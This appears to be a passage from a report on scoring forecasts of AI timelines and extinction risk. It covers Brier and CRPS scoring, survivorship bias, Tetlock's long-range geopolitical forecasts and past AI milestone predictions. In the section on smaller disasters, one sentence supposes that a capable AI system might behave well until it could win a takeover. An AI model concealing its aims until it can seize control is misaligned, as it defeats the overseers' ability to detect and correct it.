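The total is 2.20, so the average is 0.22. That number alone doesn't show what the forecaster did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found in 1973 that an average Brier score splits into three parts:

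Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term compares each stated probability with how often those events happened. Events given 80% happened 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2, or 0.04 when squared. Events given 20% happened 20% of the time, so their gap is zero. The squared gap averages 0.02 over the ten forecasts, and lower is better.

Resolution measures how far the rate of events in each group is from the overall rate, which was 40%. The groups' rates were 60% and 20%, so both differ from it by 0.2, and squaring that gives a resolution of 0.04. Higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

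A rival who said 40% every time would have perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.24. Anyone who knows the base rate can be well calibrated, so good calibration is not enough. The opposite fault, resolution without good calibration, is also common. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it fell only about half the time when the forecasters gave it 80% or more.

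Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* makes these terms easier to understand by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, so that 80% becomes 60%. The calibration term is how much this replacement improves the score. The resolution term is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of 40%.

Ten questions are too few for these figures to show much. If one more of the events given 80% had happened, the score would have been 0.16 instead of 0.22, and the calibration would have been perfect. The split is also uninformative when almost every forecast has a different probability. With ten different probabilities, each group contains only one event, and the formula attributes the entire Brier score to poor calibration. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping nearby probabilities, but *Weighted Brier score decompositions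 for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* cautions that this alters the data, and that the estimates of the three parts are biased anyway.

### Scoring a spread over dates

A timeline gives a probability for each possible date. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats it as a long series of yes-or-no questions: will AGI have arrived by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on? In symbols, it is

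∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the stated probability that the event will have happened by date x, y is the date on which it happened, and the term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. This is the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, and for dates the answer comes out in years. A forecaster who names a single date and is five years out scores five. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next twenty years scores about 1.7 if the event comes after ten years, and 6.7 if it comes tomorrow.

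The log score for dates uses only the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date the event happened. A forecaster who puts all their probability on 2034 therefore gets an infinite penalty if AGI arrives in 2035, while the CRPS penalty is about one year.

Any such score needs a baseline, and Siegert shows how much the choice matters. Forecasts of European summer temperatures had an average CRPS of 0.14 degrees, against 0.22 for a baseline forecast based on all the years together. But temperatures were rising, and a simple forecast that also used the previous year's temperature scored 0.18. Using that forecast as the baseline cut the apparent resolution nearly in half. AI benchmark scores rise much more steeply than temperatures, so a fair test compares a forecaster with someone who simply extends the trend.

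The CRPS is hard to apply to AGI because AGI may never arrive. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that it won't arrive before 2100. If part of that 20% stands for "never" and AGI does arrive, the formula adds a penalty for every year after its arrival, so the total is infinite. Organisers therefore have to choose a last deadline and leave later years out of the score.

A more pressing difficulty is that AGI hasn't arrived yet, by most definitions, and people want to score forecasts now. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, score only what the forecast implied about the period that researchers have observed. If the event hasn't happened by date c, the log score is

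−ln(1 − F(c)),

or minus the log of the probability that it would not have happened by now. Someone who had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving by today would score −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The matching version of the CRPS adds up F(x)² until today and stops.

*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the log version remains proper. An earlier adaptation of the CRPS seems not to be proper, according to *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021), although its inventors had claimed it was. The scoring date also has to be independent of the event. A critic breaks that condition by waiting until a forecaster looks wrong before adding up their scores.

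Even a proper score of this kind tests only the part of a forecast that covers dates already past. Suppose two people each gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by now, but one expects it by 2035 and the other not before 2090. They get the same score, and nothing that has happened so far can show whose forecast is better.

### How much a year without AGI shows

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. That ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other. If one forecaster gave the outcome four times the probability that the other did, a reader who found them equally credible beforehand should now put odds of four to one on the first.

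Suppose that in 2026 one person's median forecast is 2030, four years away, and another's is 2047, the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 21 years away. For simplicity, suppose also that each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the cumulative chance over T years as 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is the chance each year. A 1% chance each year therefore comes to 63.4% over a century, but people often add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. By the same formula, a median of four years means a chance of about 16% a year, and a median of 21 years about 3%.

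| Years without AGI | Chance of this, by the four-year forecast | Chance of this, by the 21-year forecast | Factor in favour of the later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 94% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 88% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 18% | 72% | 4 |

If 2030 passes without AGI, the evidence will favour the second forecaster over the first by less than two to one, though many people will say that the first was wrong. It would take 21 years without AGI for the evidence to favour the second by 20 to one, and by then the second forecaster's median date would have arrived.

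AGI's arrival would be stronger evidence than its continued absence. If AGI arrived after exactly two years, that would favour the earlier forecast by a factor of about four, as much as ten years without AGI would favour the later one. Arrival at any time in the next eleven years or so would favour the earlier forecast at least slightly.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. Another person with a median of 2030 might think AGI very unlikely before 2029 and give only 5% to the first two years. Two years without AGI would then be no evidence against them relative to the 21-year forecaster, who gave those years slightly more than 5%. To be scored early, a forecaster has to publish the whole probability curve, not just the median.

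### Extinction and a factor of 1.03

In the XPT, the median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The first figure is about eight times the second, and a government might act quite differently depending on which it believed.

If humanity survives, the Brier scores are 0.03² = 0.0009 and 0.0038² ≈ 0.000014. The first is 62 times the second, but the probabilities the two forecasters gave survival, 97% and 99.62%, differ by a factor of only 1.03. A reader who was evenly split between the forecasters in 2022 should therefore be 50.7% in favour of the superforecaster in 2100. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, each year of survival moves the odds by about 0.03%.

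It would take more than a hundred independent outcomes like this one, all survivals, to favour the lower figure by a factor of 20. Extinction would be much stronger evidence than a single survival, favouring the expert by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

### Only survivors can keep score

Doctors in a medical trial record deaths as well as survivals, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. This biases the data as well as leaving a gap in it, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low.

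If a hundred worlds each had a 3% risk of extinction by 2100, about three would go extinct. In the other ninety-seven or so, anyone scoring the forecasts in 2100 would give a forecaster who said 3% a worse score than a rival who said zero, even though 3% was the correct risk. The rival would score worse only in the worlds that went extinct, where no one would be left to score the forecasts.

If humanity survives, the Brier score is p² and the log score is −ln(1 − p), so a forecast of zero scores best under either rule. Both rules are proper only if organisers can apply them whether or not humanity survives. It is debatable whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. If they can't, the factor of 1.03 becomes exactly 1.

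The public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that this favors forecasters who always predict disaster. They simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who added a large fixed amount to every forecast. Over all cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the second did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the first.

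Forecasters judged by a single outcome can face serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were eventually acquitted.

The usual remedy, which *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends, is to group forecasts by their stated probability and never by their outcome. An analyst collects every forecast of 3% and counts how often the event followed. This works for earthquakes because the quiet years are also on record. It can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to record it, so every group would contain only forecasts that people survived.

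### Little reward for care near zero

Forecasts of rare events would be hard to score even if someone could always record the outcome. Suppose a tournament reduces a forecaster's payout by $1,000 for each point of Brier score. A forecaster who believes a risk is 0.1% but writes 1% has overstated it tenfold, but should expect to lose only (0.01 − 0.001)² × $1,000, or about 8 cents. One who believes a risk is 50% but writes 60% should expect to lose $10. The payout therefore gives forecasters very little incentive to work out whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%.

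Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore prefer the log score for such questions. The log score penalizes the tenfold mistake about a third as heavily as the mistake between 50% and 60%, whereas the Brier score penalizes it less than a hundredth as heavily. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But nobody would be left to apply that penalty after extinction, so the log score discourages a forecast of zero for extinction no more than the Brier score does.

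More elaborate scoring rules don't remove the difficulty. Waghmare and Ziegel report that for any forecast of a quantity, there is another with almost the same expected score but different tails, meaning different probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. When Tetlock and colleagues studied long-range political forecasts, they avoided the problem by choosing kinds of change with a base rate between 5% and 25% over 25 years.

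Some people would rather drop proper scoring rules and penalize underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, since underestimates could do far more damage. Karger and colleagues reject this, even if officials ignore any risk below 1%. They would teach officials to take small risks seriously rather than change the forecasts. That seems right, because an official can add a safety margin to an honest figure of 0.5% but can't recover that figure after forecasters have inflated it by an unknown amount.

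### Warnings that change the outcome

Scoring rules also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. That assumption is safe for rain, but a warning about AI is often meant to change what people do. Karger and colleagues remark that it would be poor form to celebrate having foreseen a preventable train crash. However, a forecaster who predicts a crash and then helps prevent it gets a bad score.

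Suppose the risk of some disaster is 50% if nobody raises the alarm, and that stating a probability p lowers the risk to 0.5 × (1 − p). A forecaster who says 50% is wrong, because saying so cuts the risk to 25%. A forecast of 33% matches the risk that it produces. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 37.5%, at which the actual risk is about 31%. The Brier score is no longer proper here, because a slightly exaggerated warning makes the outcome more predictable and so gets a better expected score.

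Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to use it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts of early AGI may attract money and talent that make it arrive earlier, and a scorer would then credit the forecasters with foresight for something they partly caused.

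A scorer also has to check whether a forecast's conditions were met. Christiano's 50% forecast of a takeover applied only to AI development at full speed. If governments slow AI down and no takeover follows, the forecast should get no score, although a scorer who overlooked the condition would give it a Brier score of 0.25. If development goes ahead at full speed and there is no takeover, the outcome will count against him by a factor of about two compared with someone who said 1%.

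### Getting more from the outcomes there are

One partial remedy for some of these problems is to pool many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. If the events are independent and someone can record whether or not each one happens, it takes about 80 questions on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the first forecaster if the first is right, and about 160 to reach the same ratio in favor of the second if the second is right. A tournament could ask that many questions about rare but survivable events.

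The hard part is finding questions whose outcomes are independent. Fifty questions about AI in the same year may all depend on whether one new model turns out well, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single question. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing early signs that are strongly correlated with the distant outcome but only weakly correlated with one another. In 2015 experts picked three such signs for a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. But how strongly the signs are correlated with the outcome remains a guess until the outcome is known.

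Another remedy is to ask about smaller disasters, which would leave people alive to score the forecasts. LEAP's question about an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is a good example. Experts put the probability at 62% and the public at 35%, so either outcome will favour one forecast over the other by a factor of at least 1.7. On the log scale, that is about twenty times as much evidence as a factor of 1.03.

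That evidence bears on extinction only if the risk of AI accidents and the risk of extinction are correlated, and people disagree about whether they are. One person might expect many accidents and no extinction because each accident teaches people to be more careful, while another might expect few accidents before a takeover because a capable system would behave well until it could win. A run of medium-sized disasters would not support either view of extinction, though it would show who had judged the risk of accidents well.

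For warnings that change behaviour, Karger and colleagues propose that forecasters give two probabilities, one if a policy goes ahead and one if it doesn't. The difference is the policy's estimated benefit. They measure it in absolute terms because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 saves more people than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional questions, because officials can't learn from a probability alone what their decisions would change.

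With such a pair, a scorer can ignore the forecast whose condition wasn't met, so a successful warning no longer hurts the forecaster's score. But the outcome then tests only the forecast for the path that governments took, and never the warning itself. The difference between the two forecasts is also easy to misread as the policy's effect. Governments are more likely to act when danger is high, so a forecaster could reasonably give a higher risk to the case where the policy goes ahead, even while believing that it helps.

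Tetlock and colleagues rescored old forecasts as if certain near misses had happened, such as Iran getting a nuclear weapon before 2022 or a nuclear war breaking out. Treating Iran as a nuclear power increased the experts' lead over non-experts, and adding a nuclear war eliminated it. Anyone who wants to give AI forecasters credit for near misses will first have to persuade others that those events nearly happened.

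## How long-range forecasts have fared outside AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2050, but many people made forecasts decades ago about years that have now passed. Their results are the closest thing to a test of whether anyone can forecast 25 years ahead. Few researchers have checked these forecasts, and those who tried found them harder to check than they expected.

### Old forecasts that are hard to mark

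In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined how much the organisation should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Most of the arguments he had seen relied on anecdotes, with optimists citing a few predictions that look prescient and pessimists a few failures. He looked for large collections of old forecasts that someone had checked systematically and found a few, but concluded that he could learn little from them.

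Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a program that plays brilliant chess but does nothing else would count. Others are precise but lack the right data to check them against. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the people who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

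Even forecasts that can be scored right or wrong may reveal little about skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration usually can't be checked. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the past trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

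He therefore commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which examined 16 documents from 1964 to 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

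| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extended measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judged trends without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Built models | 109 | 38% |
| Wrote scenarios or played games | 133 | 30% |
| Asked experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins's test doesn't support her conclusion that every method beats guessing. It could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and she took the absence of such proof as evidence that it was better. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and the experts' success rate was below that. The table isn't good evidence against experts in general either, because almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and a single NASA document supplied the whole second row.

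Success rates also barely changed with how far ahead the forecasts looked: 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only a six-year one, so similar success rates don't show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones.

The notes to the Open Philanthropy review list odder problems. Forecasters in 1978 expected 55.2% of Canadian women of working age to be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because employment had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early to pass under the 30% rule. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

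Mullins had earlier led a larger study of technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Her team checked 1,055 forecasts, and in that study the short-range ones did do better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found the same in a related analysis, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

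Fye and colleagues report that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't determine why from their data. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had.

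### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

The psychologist Philip Tetlock was long sceptical of long-range forecasts. In a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, he and Dan Gardner wrote in 2015 that nobody could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and educated generalists to make forecasts about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those forecasts came due in 2022, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2023.

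Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a given country or whether two countries' shared border would move. Tetlock picked these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change, which he thought gave forecasters a fair chance. He counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. There were four nuclear experts in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine border experts.

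Forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and choosing probabilities in multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%. Anyone who thought a risk was closer to zero than to 10% had to enter zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second gives every country the base rate for the period, which gives the rule an unfair advantage because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many countries would change. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

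| Subject and years ahead | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all periods, nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Expertise made no real difference on borders, where experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092.

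Errors grew with the length of the forecast in both fields, about two and a half times as fast for border forecasts as for nuclear ones. Part of that growth arises because more countries change in 25 years than in five, so comparing the errors with the base rate's is more informative. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was still only about half the base rate's. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

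A second measure leads to the same conclusion. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case of change than to a case without change. Guessing would give 50%. The figure for nuclear experts was 98% at five years and 97% at 25, and for non-experts it fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

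The nuclear experts were good at judging which countries would become nuclear powers. Their 25-year forecasts averaged between 71% and 75% for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all went on to test weapons and declare themselves nuclear states. Non-experts gave those countries between 51% and 54%, and gave higher probabilities than the experts to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. One of the commentators, Etel Solingen, suspects that the non-experts expected threatened states to stop trusting their protectors and build a bomb if they could, and gave too little weight to sanctions, military force and domestic politics. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

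The experts' main error was on Iran, where they did slightly worse than the non-experts. On average, they gave it a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power, and the non-experts gave it 46%. If Iran counts as a nuclear power from 2008, the experts' overall lead grows from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also count, the lead shrinks to 0.36, according to the original study. In the reply, Tetlock and colleagues write that the lead "would vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. Their own calculation doesn't support that unless the chain reaction spreads well beyond those three countries.

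All of this rests on very few events, because only three countries changed status. The researchers tested the experts' lead on 126 pairs of average scores, but these came from 42 questions, each with three overlapping deadlines, and most of the countries appeared in both years. They reported odds of under one in a thousand that the lead arose by chance. The lead is probably real, but much less certain than those odds suggest.

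### How a small risk adds up

Because the forecasters gave three deadlines for each country, Tetlock and colleagues could also check whether people understood how risk accumulates. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century if each year is independent of the others.

Adding up yearly risks of 1% overstates the total risk. The error is small over ten years, where adding gives 10% and the correct figure is 9.6%, but large over a century, where adding gives 100%. The opposite mistake is to judge a country or a technology as "risky", attach a number to that impression, and give much the same number whatever the deadline.

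The forecasters gave higher estimates for longer deadlines, but usually not high enough. On average, they raised their estimates by four percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year deadlines, and by another eight points between the 10-year and 25-year deadlines. If the risk is constant, someone who gives a 20% chance over five years should give 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower figures for the later deadlines than their first answer implied, and the nuclear experts came closest to the implied figures.

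The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with what their ten-year estimates would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Years from 1997 | Experts' forecast | Implied by their 10-year figure | Non-experts' forecast | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
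| 10 | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages are close to consistent, while the non-experts' rise far too slowly. Averaging could explain some of that. If half a group sees no risk and the other half sees a large one, the group's average can never rise above 50%, even when every member is consistent. The table also shows that two mistakes can cancel out, because the non-experts started with a much higher risk than the experts but raised it so little for longer periods that the two groups nearly agreed about the century as a whole.

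The same check is useful for AI forecasts. The median expert on the LEAP panel, assuming rapid progress, put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If the first 1% covers five years, a constant risk at that rate would come to about 5% by 2050 and 14% by 2100. So either the panelists adjusted too little for the last fifty years, or they think the world will be safer if it gets through the first few decades. The second view is reasonable, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

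### Whether the experts cried wolf

Specialists in a danger have a motive to exaggerate it, since their funding and standing depend on people taking it seriously. Tetlock and colleagues expected some exaggeration from the nuclear experts, but found less of it than among the non-experts. Experts' forecasts exceeded the actual rate of proliferation by one percentage point on average, and non-experts' by three. When forecasters gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear by some deadline, non-experts were wrong 45% of the time and experts 23%. Experts also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear.

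Border forecasters erred in the other direction. Experts and non-experts alike gave too little probability to change, by two or three points on average.

Pakistan, after 1997, was the only country on the 1988 and 1997 lists to go nuclear within five years of a forecast, which makes some of the figures less impressive than they sound. In the reply, Tetlock and colleagues point out that a government that acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in only 4% of the others. The 82% seems to mean that nine of the eleven experts gave Pakistan at least 30%.

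People often make the same accusation against AI researchers who warn of extinction, so it is still useful to know that working on a danger doesn't always lead people to overrate it. The result doesn't establish that AI experts are equally restrained, though. The nuclear specialists were less alarmed about nuclear weapons than the generalists were, while in the XPT the domain experts were more alarmed about AI than the superforecasters were.

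### Is long-range forecasting possible at all?

Radical sceptics, as Tetlock and colleagues call them, think that history is like the weather, where tiny errors in the starting measurements ruin a forecast within weeks. They argue that small events push the world onto a different path, and that nobody can detect such events in advance or tell whether the world will drift back. On this view, anyone who seems to have long-range foresight has been lucky. Moderate optimists, or "meliorists", reply that some systems return to a stable course after a disturbance, and that these can stay predictable for decades even if most of history isn't.

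Sceptics reasonably object that the researchers behind the nuclear result chose easy questions from a quiet period. Any newspaper reader in 1997, for example, could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues respond that the experts still beat the generalists when only hard cases count. But their narrowest set of hard cases consists of the three countries that did go nuclear, and scoring only events that happened rewards whoever gave high probabilities, so the result for that set proves little. The wider sets, which add Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, are better evidence.

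The optimists' weakest argument is a projection. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it. The result suggested that nuclear experts would still do better at 100 years than a forecaster who always says 50%, while border forecasters would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. But three points are few to fit a curve to, and always saying 50% is a weak baseline. Most countries never change, so saying "no change" every time scores far better.

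Daniel Treisman, another commentator, offers an explanation for why one subject went well and the other didn't. He argues that expertise helps when the causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so regular that everybody knows them. A nuclear bomb requires certain materials, a programme to make them and a government willing to bear the cost, whereas borders move for many local reasons. Treisman adds that long-range forecasts can even be easier than short-range ones, and gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, similarly suggests that proliferation may be technical enough that a well-informed outsider is bound to miss something important.

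Tetlock and colleagues would like sceptics and optimists to state their predictions before the next study. A sceptic might predict that expertise gives no advantage beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An optimist might predict an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear result of 0.40 would be four standard deviations from the sceptic's prediction and little more than one from the optimist's, while the border result would fit the sceptic's prediction better. The researchers wrote these illustrative predictions after seeing the data, so neither side had committed to them in advance. Still, the nuclear result is one clear success for the optimists, and the claim that long-range forecasting is impossible on every subject now looks too strong.

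### Which of these cases AI resembles

Forecasts of computing power most resemble the long-range forecasts that went well. Chips, data centres and electricity supplies take years to build, leave public records and follow measurable trends, and forecasts about computing were the most accurate in the older technology studies. Forecasting which countries or companies will be able to train the largest AI systems is also a little like forecasting proliferation, because both depend on costly equipment that few suppliers can provide and that specialists can watch for.

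Forecasting a date for AGI differs from the questions Tetlock asked. He chose subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change in 25 years, and he asked about dozens of countries. By 1997 specialists could also study states that had built nuclear weapons and states that had given up trying. AGI is a single event with no earlier cases. It is also hardly a slow-moving variable, since the pooled date for it on Metaculus moved by almost four decades in about six years.

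The nuclear experts' skill would also be of little help in forecasting AGI. Their advantage over non-experts came almost entirely from ranking countries by risk, which the resolution term of the Brier score rewards. Their calibration was barely better. There are no other cases to rank AGI against, and the whole dispute is about how likely AGI is and when it would arrive.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were worse at predicting when something would happen than people who extended measured trends. This applies to AGI too, because most experts on the LEAP panel already think it will probably arrive this century and disagree mainly about when. The finding is a reason to give trend-based timelines more weight than expert surveys, as long as the trend measures the right thing. For example, a steady rise in computing power doesn't show how much of it AGI needs.

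Questions about how society will respond to AI look more like the border questions. Adoption, regulation, strikes and wars over chips could each have many different outcomes for local reasons, and experts on borders had no advantage over educated outsiders even on five-year forecasts.

Extinction and takeover are most like the question about nuclear war. Neither has ever happened, so forecasters can't start from a base rate, and the nuclear experts' good scores on war depend on none having occurred since 1997. This lack of precedent is a bigger obstacle than distance. Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years is a short-range forecast by Tetlock's standards, but no forecaster has ever had the chance to be right or wrong about that kind of event.

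## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. More recent forecasts predict AI's capabilities and revenue, often only a year or two ahead, so some forecasters have already scored their own predictions.

### Predictions since 1950

The best-known check of the older forecasts is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute, a research group worried about the dangers of AI, had collected 257 statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint if someone had given a range.

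More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after they made their prediction. That is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will check the result. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. They also reported that experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already proved wrong.

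The finding about experts was a mistake. Katja Grace pointed out in 2016 that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column for how people arrived at their dates, in which "expert authority" was one of several labels. An AI researcher who reasoned from a model would have been counted as a non-expert. Both men accepted the correction.

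The sample also wasn't random, and people who think AI is centuries away seldom publish a date. The habit of predicting AI 15 to 25 years ahead doesn't refute a forecast made today, because it can produce a right answer even after sixty years of wrong ones. Someone who followed it in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, a range that includes the current Metaculus date.

### Survey dates that moved

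Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers the same questions in several surveys, so we can measure how their forecasts change. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period, from 2164 to 2116.

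Both shifts shortened the expected wait by a little over a third. In 2022 respondents expected HLMI in 38 years, and a year later they expected it in 24. The expected wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Respondents may have decided that AI in general was moving faster and shortened all their forecasts by a similar proportion.

A revision to a forecast is a fault if it was predictable, but not necessarily if it was large. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and thinks next year's news has a two-thirds chance of raising that figure to 45% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 15%. Their expected figure for next year is 35%, so they should say 35% now. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go have failed to use something they already know. A steady drift towards earlier dates is especially hard to excuse, because each year without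 AGI should, on its own, make the expected date later.

The surveys' HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 round, barely moved for six years, and then jumped in one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two rounds, and it is sensible for researchers to revise sharply after a surprise. The size of the jump still counts against the 2022 forecast, which must have given such systems too little probability. The Metaculus date has moved much further, so it looks worse in this respect.

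### Milestones the surveys dated

The 2016 survey also covered narrower achievements, and some of the predicted dates have passed. The researchers expected AI to translate languages by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do both passably by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot did. The dates for driving a truck (2027), working in a shop (2031) and writing a bestseller (2049) are still ahead.

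The largest error was in mathematics. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of routinely thinking up and proving theorems fit for the top journals by around 2060. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI, by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions over a couple of months, all verified by proof-checking software. People had posed those questions, so the part of the forecast about thinking up theorems remains unmet, but the part about proving them was more than thirty years too late.

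### A forecast about million-dollar problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven hard problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve another or substantially help solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

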